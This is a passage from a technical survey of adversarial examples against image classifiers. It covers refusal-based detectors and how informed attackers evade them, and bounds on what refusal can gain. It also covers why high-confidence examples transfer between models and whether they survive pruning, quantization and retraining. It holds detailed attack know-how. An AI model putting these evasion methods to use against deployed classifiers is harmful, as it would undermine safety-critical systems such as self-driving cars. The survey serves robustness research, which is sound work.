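Cao and Gong object that when a detector refuses an input, a person would probably have to label it, which is hard to arrange for a self-driving car. Their alternative, from *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017), always gives an answer. It samples 1,000 random points from a small cube around the input, classifies each with the network and returns the most common label. The attacker's second condition is now that the wrong class must win this vote.

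If the boundary were flat, voting would change nothing, because more than half the volume of a cube centred just inside the wrong class would lie in that class. Voting helps where the wrong class occupies a corner or a thin sliver. Suppose a network is wrong only where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, and the original input is (−1, −1). The nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), 1.41 units away.

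The network can instead classify each point by a majority vote over the square that extends 1 unit from it in each direction. Around (0.1, 0.1), the wrong class covers only 30% of the square, so the vote restores the correct label. Around (0.5, 0.5), it covers 56%, so the vote is wrong. The closest point at which the wrong class reaches half the vote is (0.41, 0.41), which is 2 units from the original, so voting increases the worst-case distance from 1.41 to 2.

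Cao and Gong chose the largest cube that did not reduce accuracy on unaltered validation images. It extended 0.3 in each direction for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's targeted ℓ2 attack with κ = 0 always succeeded against the plain networks, but against the vote it succeeded only 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. Cruder attacks did better against the vote because they overshot the decision boundary. Targeted FGSM succeeded on 72% of attempts against the plain CIFAR-10 network and 50% against the vote.

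Raising κ to about 20 restored the ℓ2 attack's success rate to 100% on MNIST, with perturbations 70% larger on average than at κ = 0. The 70% figure overstates the protection, because many images did not need such a high margin. When Cao and Gong kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image across a range of κ values, the average size was 2.65, which is 32% more than the plain network's 2.01. On CIFAR-10 the increase was 44%.

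These distances are upper bounds, because all the examples came from attacks on the plain network, and an attack designed for the vote might find closer ones. However, some of the MNIST images at κ = 20 had changed so much that a person would struggle to recognise the original digit, so not all of these successes are real adversarial examples.

### Comparing predictions before and after simplification

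Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, runs the network on the original input and on simplified copies of it. Two ways to simplify an image are to reduce the number of brightness levels and to apply median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If an attack raises a pixel in a handwritten digit from 0.1 to 0.4, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes that change, because both values round to 0.

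For each simplified copy of the image, the detector sums the absolute differences between the model's class probabilities before and after simplification, giving a score from 0 to 2. It rejects the input if any copy's score exceeds a threshold, which is set so that about 5% of legitimate inputs are rejected. To succeed, an attacker needs a wrong prediction that hardly changes when the detector simplifies the image.

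On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% to 100% of successful Carlini-Wagner examples, depending on the norm and target, but only 55% of those from iterative FGSM and 21% of those from FGSM. Xu and colleagues had adjusted the attacks to produce confident errors where possible, because their networks were so confident on ordinary images that low-confidence predictions would have been easy to reject. The detector can therefore catch an adversarial example even when the network gives the wrong class a high softmax probability before the input is simplified. Xu and colleagues suspect that it caught fewer FGSM and iterative FGSM examples because their perturbations were larger and the simplifications mainly remove small ones.

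Those attackers did not know about the detector. Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who did, using MNIST. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 68% of images when pixels could change without limit, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. This protection did not extend to the larger images in ImageNet. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested feature squeezing there with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. It caught at most 0.3% of the examples from attackers who knew about it, even with a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary images.

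### The 2017 study of ten detectors

In the influential early study *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined the gap between informed and uninformed attackers. They tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three detectors were additional neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, and three used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. Two used other statistical tests, one randomised the network, and one blurred the image.

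Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first did not know a detector existed, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its design but not its trained parameters. Six detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the first attacker, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector that had caught 99% of examples from simple attacks caught 81% from the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, while wrongly flagging 28% of ordinary images.

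The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The effectiveness of the blurring defence depends on what the attacker knows. Blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of low-confidence examples made without knowledge of the defence. High-confidence examples made without that knowledge could survive blurring, but only with about three times the distortion. An attacker who knew about the blurring needed no more distortion, on average, than against an undefended network, so testing the defence with high-confidence examples alone would have overestimated its worst-case robustness by a factor of about three.

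High confidence also helped the partly informed attacker. Against one detector that examined the network's inner layers, examples made on a separately trained copy succeeded 84% of the time at low confidence and 98% at high confidence. The high-confidence examples had 28% more distortion.

The most resilient of the ten detectors checked whether predictions stayed the same when dropout randomly switched off units. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew about the detector needed about five times as much distortion on average, but the changes were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only detector they had not completely broken.

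### Flagging examples that are too deep

If a detector looks only for fragile predictions, an attacker can respond by moving the input further from the decision boundary. Yu, Hu and colleagues designed a detector to catch adversarial examples both near the boundary and far from it. Its first test adds random noise and flags the input if the prediction changes a lot. Its second test runs an adversarial attack on the input and flags it if the attack needs too many steps to change the label.

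The two tests rely on the fact that random noise rarely changes the label a model gives an ordinary photograph, while a gradient-based attack can change it in a few steps. An adversarial example just over the decision boundary tends to fail the noise test. One deep inside the wrong class passes the noise test but tends to fail the gradient test, because it is unusually hard to move out of that class.

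The ImageNet results showed this conflict. The noise test caught 58.5% of the examples from one informed attack, while the step-counting test for a chosen target class caught 20.5%. For another version of the attack, the noise test caught 6.6% and the step-counting test caught 72.4%. With the full detector set to flag 20% of ordinary images, the lowest detection rate across six informed attacks was 49%. This fell to 26.4% when the detector was set to flag 10%.

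Attacks at either extreme risk detection, but attacks between them can evade it. About half the examples from the strongest attack evaded the detector, even though it rejected one in five ordinary images. The method also took about 5 seconds per ordinary image and worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the network tolerated less noise and the images lay further from the decision boundary.

*USAD* (June 2026) tests whether a batch of inputs differs statistically from ordinary data. Against attacks designed to fool the classifier while making the batch look normal, it detected 81.8% of batches containing ten adversarial examples, and larger batches were easier to detect. The test could suit a service that receives many inputs from the same source. However, it does not decide whether to accept any individual input, so its detection rate cannot be converted into the distance to the nearest misclassified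 input that would be accepted.

### How much refusal can gain

Tramèr proved that the option to refuse is worth, at most, about a doubling of the budget, if computation is free. Suppose a system with refusal is robust on x at a budget of ε. One can use it to build a classifier that always answers and is robust on x at ε/2:

1. Run the system on the altered input, which lies within ε/2 of x, and return its label if it gives one.
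2. If the system refuses, search within ε/2 of the altered input for any point that it accepts, and return that point's label.

The search must succeed, because x is within the search radius and the system accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system must have labelled it correctly. In reverse, a similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a system with refusal that is robust at ε. This system refuses any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2.

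Neither construction is practical for a neural network, because the search is too hard. But Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation, so a highly robust detector should be as surprising as an equally robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known.

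Results for one CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. Another paper reported success on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. The most likely explanation is that most of these papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, or used attacks that accounted for it but were too weak.

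Feature squeezing is among the 12. Its implied robust accuracy on ImageNet is at least 67%, while the best classifier had 54%. The detector that tests for both fragile and deep examples exceeds the benchmark only slightly, at 7% against 5%. CCAT was not in the survey, but its results look plausible by the same standard. Its error rate of 52.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 2 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a classifier with roughly 48% robust accuracy at a budget of 1. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 66% at a budget of 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

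The factor of two also appears in certified results, which do not depend on the strength of any attack. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a certified system with refusal reached 37% at 8/255.

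## Why confidence can protect an example when the model differs

An attacker often cannot craft an example on the exact model that will receive it. The developer may retrain the model after the attacker crafts the example, or the attacker may have only a surrogate trained on other data. The example still works if the target model gives some wrong class a higher logit than the correct class. A large margin for the wrong class on the model used to craft the example seems to help, because the target's logits can then differ from that model's by a fair amount and still produce the error.

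### A guarantee from the margin

Let x′ be an example that gives a wrong class a logit margin of κ on the surrogate. If the target's margin for that class at x′ differs by less than κ, it must be above zero, so the target makes the same mistake:

> if |target margin − surrogate margin| < κ, then target margin > 0

If no logit at x′ differs by more than η between the two models, the margin between any two logits differs by at most 2η. An example with κ = 10 therefore survives any update that changes each logit at x′ by less than 5. An example that barely crosses the boundary, with a margin of 0.1, is guaranteed to survive only if each logit changes by less than 0.05.

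The argument does not depend on the target's training, so it applies to both an updated model and an unrelated one. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) gives a bound of the same form for a loss that the attacker tries to lower. The target's loss on an adversarial example is at most the surrogate's loss plus the largest difference between the two models' losses near that example.

The guarantee is useful only if the two models' logits have comparable scales. If the target has the same boundary as the surrogate but logits twice as large, the two margins differ by κ, so the guarantee does not apply even though the example is certain to transfer. Scales can differ far more than that. The distilled network in Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) had logits about 80 times as large as an ordinary network's.

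Adversarially trained networks also differ from ordinary networks in which inputs they are confident about, and no single scaling factor can correct this difference, according to *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

The difference between the models also has to be small at x′ itself. Two accurate models agree on most ordinary images because training pushed both towards the correct label. Training did not do this at x′, which the attacker chose because the surrogate is wrong there. A light update to a model may leave its logits at x′ almost unchanged, but between unrelated models the difference can easily exceed κ, and an attacker without access to the target cannot check whether it does.

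### Two linear models

The linear example shows how the disagreement grows during an attack. Suppose the surrogate and the target both give the original input a score of 20, and their weight vectors both have length 5 but differ by an angle θ. The attacker moves the input a distance d directly against the surrogate's weight vector. The surrogate's score falls by 5d, but the target's falls by only 5d cos θ. The example therefore reaches the target's boundary at a distance of 20/(5 cos θ), or 4/cos θ.

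| cos θ | Angle | Distance to the target's boundary | Surrogate's margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 4 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 4.44 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 40 | 180 |
| 0 | 90° | never reached | – |

A margin of 10 is ample against a target that has turned by 8°, and useless against one that has turned by 60°.

The disagreement between the two margins is 5d(1 − cos θ), which is zero at the original input and grows with the distance d. At cos θ = 0.1, each unit of distance adds 5 to the surrogate's margin and 4.5 to the disagreement, so κ grows only 0.5 per unit faster than the disagreement. In this case, the guarantee begins to hold at exactly the distance where the example starts to transfer. The guarantee fails between poorly aligned models because the attack increases the disagreement between their margins.

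"Never" applies only to perturbations in the surrogate's direction. If the two weight vectors are perpendicular, an attacker who knows both can move equally against each. Both scores then fall by about 3.54 per unit, and the example reaches both boundaries after 5.66 units.

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) illustrate the problem with two linear classifiers, where the adversarial direction for each fails to fool the other. They also prove that one direction works against every linear classifier that separates the same training data without error. This direction runs from a weighted average of one class to a weighted average of the other, so moving along it shifts any such classifier's score toward the second class. How far an attacker must move still depends on the classifier, so the proof does not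 guarantee that a small perturbation is enough.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved images of the MNIST digits 3 and 7 by 4 units of ℓ2 distance along the line between the two class averages, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The images fooled all three models without being optimised for confidence on a surrogate, because the models all responded to the same direction.

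### What determines the target's loss

Demontis and colleagues derive a similar formula for models in general by treating the target's loss as linear near the original input. Let ∇ℓ be the gradient of the target's loss and ∇ℓ̂ that of the surrogate's. For a perturbation δ:

> rise in the target's loss ≈ δ · ∇ℓ

Within an ℓ2 budget of ε, the perturbation that most raises the surrogate's linearised loss is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

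> δ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Putting this δ into the first line gives:

> rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ ≤ ε ‖∇ℓ‖

The upper bound on the right is the rise in the target's loss that a white-box attack would achieve, since θ is then zero. With ε = 8, a gradient of length 5 and cos θ = 0.5, the loss rises by 20, which is just enough to reach the boundary in the linear example.

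The surrogate's margin does not appear in this formula. For a given pair of models, an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient can raise the target's loss further only by moving farther. A high margin on the surrogate helps to the extent that it reflects a longer step in a direction that also affects the target.

One of the three quantities Demontis and colleagues use to explain transfer is the size of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ‖, which reflects how vulnerable the target is to any attack with a given budget. Gradient size can also make transfer easier in one direction than the other. Suppose models A and B both start with a score of 20 and the cosine between their gradients is 0.5, but A's gradient has length 5 and B's has length 10. An example crafted on A reaches B's boundary after 4 units, while one crafted on B needs 8 units to reach A's. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) attribute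 uneven transfer between networks of the same architecture to differences in gradient size in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*. However, gradient size also depends on the scale of the logits, and Demontis and colleagues compare it only between models trained with the same algorithm.

Gradient alignment is cos θ, the fraction of the white-box rise that the transferred attack achieves under the ℓ2 norm. Demontis and colleagues define the variability of the surrogate's loss separately from the derivation, as the variance of the loss at a given input when the surrogate is trained repeatedly on fresh samples of similar data. A real attack climbs to a local maximum of the surrogate's loss. If a new training sample would move that maximum, the target, trained on a different sample, probably does not share it.

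The bound holds only where the linear approximation is accurate. When the loss is curved, attacking a smooth surrogate can even work better than attacking the target directly, because the search is less likely to stop at a poor local maximum.

### How well alignment predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on the MNIST digits 8 and 9, and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. In the DREBIN tests, the attacker could only add features to malware. For MNIST, they trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. The surrogates were linear and kernel support vector machines (SVMs), logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks. They trained each with weak and with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple.

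They compared alignment with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the target, and with the target's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a white-box attack. The table gives Pearson correlations, with Kendall rank correlations in brackets.

| Dataset | Alignment and similarity of perturbations | Alignment and error ratio |
|---|---|---|
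| MNIST, 8 against 9 | 0.99 (0.93) | 0.91 (0.72) |
| DREBIN | 0.91 (0.74) | 0.69 (0.48) |

The near-perfect figure for MNIST is weaker evidence than it seems, because for a nearly linear model the best perturbation is almost the same as the gradient. The error ratio is a better test of transfer, and alignment predicted it well on MNIST and moderately on DREBIN.

Alignment could be poor even between models of the same type. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different images had an average cosine of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularised ones. In the linear example, a cosine of 0.14 would multiply the distance to the boundary by 7.1, and a cosine of 0.88 would multiply it by 1.14. At a budget of 2, examples from the weakly regularised SVM caused an average error of 22% across twelve targets, compared with 69% for examples from the strongly regularised one.

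These experiments show that attacks transfer better with a larger budget. With the strongly regularised neural network as the surrogate, average error rose from 21% at a budget of 1 to 66% at 2 and 95% at 5. The experiments do not show that high-confidence examples transfer better than minimal ones, because Demontis and colleagues used only maximum-confidence attacks, which spent the full budget, and had no minimum-distance attack for comparison. They described the advantage of high-confidence examples as "widely acknowledged" and cited earlier work for it.

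### Different gradients, similar boundaries

For large networks, the angle between gradients at the original image can be misleading. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of five ImageNet networks. At a cosine of 0.02, the linear formula would require a perturbation 50 times the distance to the surrogate's boundary.

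Yet many of the examples transferred. Liu and colleagues measured perturbations by the root mean square change per pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale. When the change was about 23, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. When it was 1.2 to 1.6, those networks classified 84% to 100% correctly, although every example fooled the network it was crafted on. The cosines are roughly consistent with the results for small perturbations, but not for large ones.

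A cosine of 0.02 is small but may still reflect some shared structure, because two random directions in a 224 × 224 colour image typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. Gradients also describe only the immediate surroundings of an image. Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of five networks around one photograph, on a plane containing one network's gradient, and found that all five lined up well.

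Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between model boundaries on MNIST. Along the surrogate network's adversarial direction, its boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original image, and the target's boundary was 0.32 units from the surrogate's. The gap was 0.63 units when the target was adversarially trained. An example that stops at the surrogate's boundary fools the target only if the target's boundary is nearer to the original image. On average, a perturbation of about 2.3 units would cover even the larger gap, and the attack in this experiment used 5 units. The gaps were much larger when the surrogate was an SVM.

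Training two networks to have different gradients reduces transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared eight pairs of small MNIST networks trained to have parallel gradients with eight pairs trained to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. Because the experiment changed the angle deliberately, it is stronger evidence than a correlation that the angle affects transfer. However, 17% is well above the zero expected from the linear example.

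*TRS* (2021) explains why perpendicular gradients are not enough to prevent transfer. Two models' curved boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together even if their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. To rule this out, the models must also be smooth, so that their gradients change slowly from one input to the next. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer, and both rise with gradient similarity. The bounds move closer together as the models become smoother, so the angle between gradients is a better predictor of transfer when the models are smooth.

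In one test, a group of MNIST networks trained only to have perpendicular gradients had a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Training them for smoothness as well raised this to 93.0%. Some of that gain probably came from making each network harder to fool, not just from reducing transfer between them.

Smoothness matters for surrogates too. Across 36 architectures, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates produced more transferable examples than ordinary ones. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that success rose when the surrogate's adversarial training used a small budget but fell when it used a large one. The paper analyses this result in terms of both smoothness and gradient similarity, so a smoother surrogate is not necessarily better.

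### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack can also raise the surrogate's confidence in ways that make transfer less likely. Let a be the distance moved in a direction that affects both models, and b the distance moved in a perpendicular direction that affects only the surrogate. Suppose the margins are:

> surrogate: 4a + 3b + b² − 20
> target: 5a − 20

At the original input, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.8. The b² term represents a peculiarity of the surrogate, which responds increasingly strongly as b grows. The table compares two attacks, each with an ℓ2 budget of 6.

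| Attack | a | b | Surrogate's margin | Target's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the initial gradient | 4.8 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| Best point within the budget | 1.6 | 5.8 | 37.2 | −12.1 (correct) |

The attack that works better on the surrogate works worse on the target because further optimisation turned the perturbation towards what is specific to the surrogate. This used up the perturbation budget that had gone towards moving the example across the target's boundary.

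*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes this as overfitting, similar to a model learning accidental features of its training data. It argues that a single-step attack underfits the surrogate and often fails even on that model, while an iterative attack fits the surrogate's particular parameters too closely. The paper suggests randomly resizing and padding the image during the attack, so that the perturbation cannot depend on details that these changes destroy. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the same rationale for a family of attacks that transform their inputs.

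The clearest evidence comes from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which varied the number of iterations from 1 to 10 at a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 16. As iterative FGSM took more steps, it fooled the other networks less often. A version with momentum, which averages out some of the changes in direction between steps, kept a high success rate. These results are consistent with overfitting, but some of the decline may come from smaller perturbations. A single FGSM step moves almost every pixel by the full budget, while an iterative attack can move a pixel back and forth and leave it short of the limit.

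Liu and colleagues may have found such a peculiarity when they plotted the decision boundaries of five networks. One network, VGG-16, had a small hole inside the region where it classified the photograph correctly, and the other four did not. An example in that hole would fool only VGG-16. They suggest that such holes may partly explain why small perturbations transfer badly. If so, minimum-modification attacks are especially prone to this problem, because they search for the nearest error of any kind, including one that no other model makes.

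Other experiments found that more optimisation helped transfer. *Face-Off* (2020) reported better transfer on face-recognition models when the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack ran for 800 iterations instead of 100. That attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so the extra iterations may simply have helped it reach the required margin. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) followed examples through more than 500 iterations and found that once an example began to transfer, it usually continued to. However, the analysis left out examples that did not transfer after 500 iterations, which would include any that had transferred earlier and then stopped for good.

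Some differences between models prevent an adversarial example from transferring, however confidently the first model misclassifies it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and at first more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then set the signs of two central pixels in every image, making them the same in a 7 and opposite in a 3. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product gives the class. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples transferred to the other. Changing the two pixels further would make the quadratic model more confident in its mistake without bringing the image any closer to the linear model's decision boundary.

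## Whether adversarial examples survive changes to the same model

Compressing or updating a model usually preserves most of what it has learned, so an adversarial example is more likely to survive the change than to transfer to an unrelated model. The example fails when the change lowers its logit margin by more than the margin's original value.

In the earlier linear example, *DeepFool* stops 4.08 units from the original input, with a margin of 0.4, and an attack with κ = 10 stops 6 units away. Suppose an update adds a constant to the score, which shifts the boundary without turning it. The *DeepFool* example fails if the constant is above 0.4, and the κ = 10 example fails only if it is above 10. If shifts in both directions are equally likely, a point almost on the boundary survives only about half of them, however small they are.

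Turning the boundary is worse for the attacker, because a turn in either direction makes the perturbation less effective. If the original input's score stays at 20, a point exactly on the boundary would not survive any turn, the *DeepFool* example survives a turn of up to about 11°, and the κ = 10 example survives one of up to 48°.

| Change | What it alters | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding pixels | the image | the input, slightly |
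| Lower numerical precision | rounding during the calculation | the logits, slightly |
| Quantization | weights, and often internal values, take only a few levels | the logits and the boundary |
| Pruning | weights or whole filters disappear | the boundary |
| Fine-tuning | training continues from the existing weights | the boundary |
| Retraining from a new random start | every weight | the boundary, often a long way |

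### Rounding the image or the arithmetic

Rounding an image to 256 brightness levels moves each pixel by at most 1/510 on the scale from 0 to 1. For a linear model with 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.1, this changes the score by at most 0.15, and usually by much less because the errors partly cancel. That could undo an adversarial example with a margin of 0.01 but not one with a margin of 1. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, but they had to correct for it in their own attacks, whose changes can be tiny. In one extreme case, they fooled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

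*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that saving adversarial images as JPGs often restored the correct label when the FGSM perturbation was small, but not when it was larger.

Lower numerical precision has a similar effect on the logits. Near 10, neighbouring values in the standard 16-bit floating-point format are about 0.008 apart, so logits of 10.003 and 10.000 both become 10. This removes the wrong class's lead of 0.003 but would hardly change a lead of 5. Rounding in the network's earlier layers adds to the error.

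### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, and developers usually fine-tune the network afterwards to recover lost accuracy. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial examples made for an unpruned network on versions that had lost 10% to 50% of their filters. The attacker crafted the examples on a surrogate with the same architecture and training data as the victim's original network. Vora and colleagues then measured how accurately the original and pruned networks classified them.

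The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy before and after 50% pruning, with the filters chosen by their ℓ2 norm.

| Network | Unaltered images | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 79.2% → 80.0% | 67.5% → 65.2% | 40.7% → 41.8% | 7.4% → 6.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 83.3% → 81.3% | 72.1% → 66.9% | 38.7% → 35.6% | 7.1% → 7.1% |
| ResNet50 | 78.1% → 70.4% | 68.3% → 60.4% | 37.1% → 33.8% | 7.8% → 8.3% |
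| VGG19 | 79.6% → 82.1% | 67.2% → 70.1% | 38.9% → 38.1% | 7.7% → 7.6% |

Pruning made little difference to any of the attacks. The largest change was for ResNet50, whose accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell by 7.9 points. Its accuracy on unaltered images also fell by 7.7 points, so the pruned network was less accurate in general.

The differences between the attacks are much larger, but they do not show that higher confidence helps examples survive pruning. PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, more than nine times the usual 8/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only ten iterations, compared with thousands in its original tests. Accuracy also does not measure how many examples survive, because a pruned network can make the same number of errors on different images. A survival rate would be the share of examples that fooled the original network and still fooled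 the pruned one, out of all those that fooled the original.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, used *DeepFool* and two iterative gradient attacks to craft examples on the original networks, which were small MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. They pruned these networks and retrained them for at least 300 epochs. Most examples still worked after light pruning. They were least effective when the network had been pruned enough to stop overfitting but had not yet lost much accuracy, and even then the protection was limited. Both studies retrained after pruning, so neither separates the effect of removing weights from that of fine-tuning.

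### Quantization

Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer bits and often does the same for its activations, the values that pass between layers. For a value x between 0 and 1, one common rule with n bits is:

> Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1)x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

Quantizing activations to 2 bits can cancel an adversarial change or amplify it, because the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If an attack raises an activation from 0.40 to 0.48, both values round to 1/3 and the change disappears. If it raises one from 0.48 to 0.52, the values round to 1/3 and 2/3, so a change of 0.04 grows to 1/3. A minimal adversarial example needs nearly all of its changes to work, so it can fail when quantization cancels only a few of them.

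In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples from the original network worked almost as well on versions quantized to more than 8 bits. At 4 bits they worked less well, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to the format's cap on large values. An attack that drives one activation very high loses some of its effect when the activation reaches the cap. Iterative FGSM with ε = 0.02 remained more effective than DeepFool at low precision.

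*Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* found that the transfer rate to quantized networks fell as low as 52.05% as the perturbations became subtler. This is close to the 50% expected if the examples lay on the decision boundary and quantization shifted that boundary at random, though the match may be a coincidence.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) did vary κ in their study of quantization, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. They trained a full-precision network and networks with 1 to 4 bits on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and ran the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack with κ = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. With a well-chosen κ, the attack's examples transferred better than those from FGSM and iterative FGSM, but needed larger perturbations. The advantage disappeared when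 either the source or the target network had both binary weights and binary activations.

This supports the use of a margin, but the main results give only the best κ for each source network. The transfer tests also did not include κ = 0, so they do not show how much survival improved over a minimum-modification attack.

Bernhard and colleagues also found that 31% of the FGSM examples that fooled the full-precision network on CIFAR-10, and 33% of those on SVHN, fooled all four quantized networks.

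Bernhard and colleagues call transfer between precisions poor, while Zhao and colleagues call it a continuing hazard. They probably differ partly because they made their networks differently. Zhao and colleagues compressed a network they had already trained, so its quantized versions inherited its weights. Bernhard and colleagues trained a network at each precision, and the networks' gradients were nearly perpendicular, so their results partly reflect retraining.

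Large perturbations survive quantization well. An adversarial patch is a small, visible square that an attacker may change without limit. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), patches made on a 32-bit network kept a mean success rate above 70% on versions of that network quantized to as few as 2 bits. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), patches rotated by 30° still succeeded more than 80% of the time at 8 bits and 70% at 2 bits.

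A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on many different images. According to *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020), universal perturbations crafted on full-precision and pruned networks fooled quantized ones at least 67% of the time at ε = 10. Those crafted on quantized networks were less effective against full-precision and pruned ones.

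*Breaking TinyML* (2026) tested 8-bit networks running on small devices. The attacker used 50,000 queries to train surrogates that imitated the 8-bit network. Examples crafted on these surrogates worked about equally well on the 8-bit and full-precision networks, which suggests that the two share many errors. The evidence is mixed, though, because the paper's comparison with other attacks shows a weaker effect on full-precision networks.

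### Retraining from a new random start

Retraining can change a model's boundary substantially even when the architecture, data and accuracy stay the same. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested *DeepFool* examples from one on the other. Only 7% transferred between the MNIST networks and 60% between the CIFAR-10 networks. The low MNIST figure fits the linear example, in which turning the boundary always makes a minimal perturbation less effective. The CIFAR-10 figure may partly reflect ordinary errors, since that type of network misclassified about 14% of unaltered images.

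Extra confidence can help adversarial examples work on retrained models. It did in the 2017 study of ten detectors, when the attacker had only a separately trained copy of one defended system. But examples in that test had to evade a detector as well as fool a classifier, so the result does not measure the effect on classification alone.

### Old examples and fresh attacks

An updated model can be easier to attack even if the old adversarial examples no longer work on it. The update could move the decision boundary past every old example, so that they all fail, while bringing another part of the boundary closer to the original images. A new attack would then need a smaller perturbation than before.

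In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) generated new adversarial examples for each compressed network, so their results do not show whether examples made for the original network would fail on its 8-bit version. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network fell to 0%, while its 8-bit version stayed at 87.9%. Random black and white pixels, a much cruder attack, reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 44.8%. Shen and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to gradient masking.

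Bernhard and colleagues found similar masking with a fully binarized CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy under iterative FGSM was 66%, compared with 7% for the full-precision network. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 reduced the binarized network's accuracy to 11%, so most of the apparent protection depended on the choice of attack. The ZOO attack estimates gradients by slightly changing a pixel and measuring the effect on the output. When activations are quantized, such a change may have no effect or cause a sudden jump, and neither gives the attack a useful direction to follow.

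An attacker can sometimes avoid the problem by crafting examples on the full-precision network and transferring them, as with the universal perturbations that fooled quantized networks at least 67% of the time.

Pruning had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack in Shen and colleagues' tests. Across seven stronger attacks, pruning ResNet-18 to 4.5 million parameters raised its average accuracy from 22% to 35%, while pruning the larger ResNet-50 to the same size lowered it from 22% to 6%.

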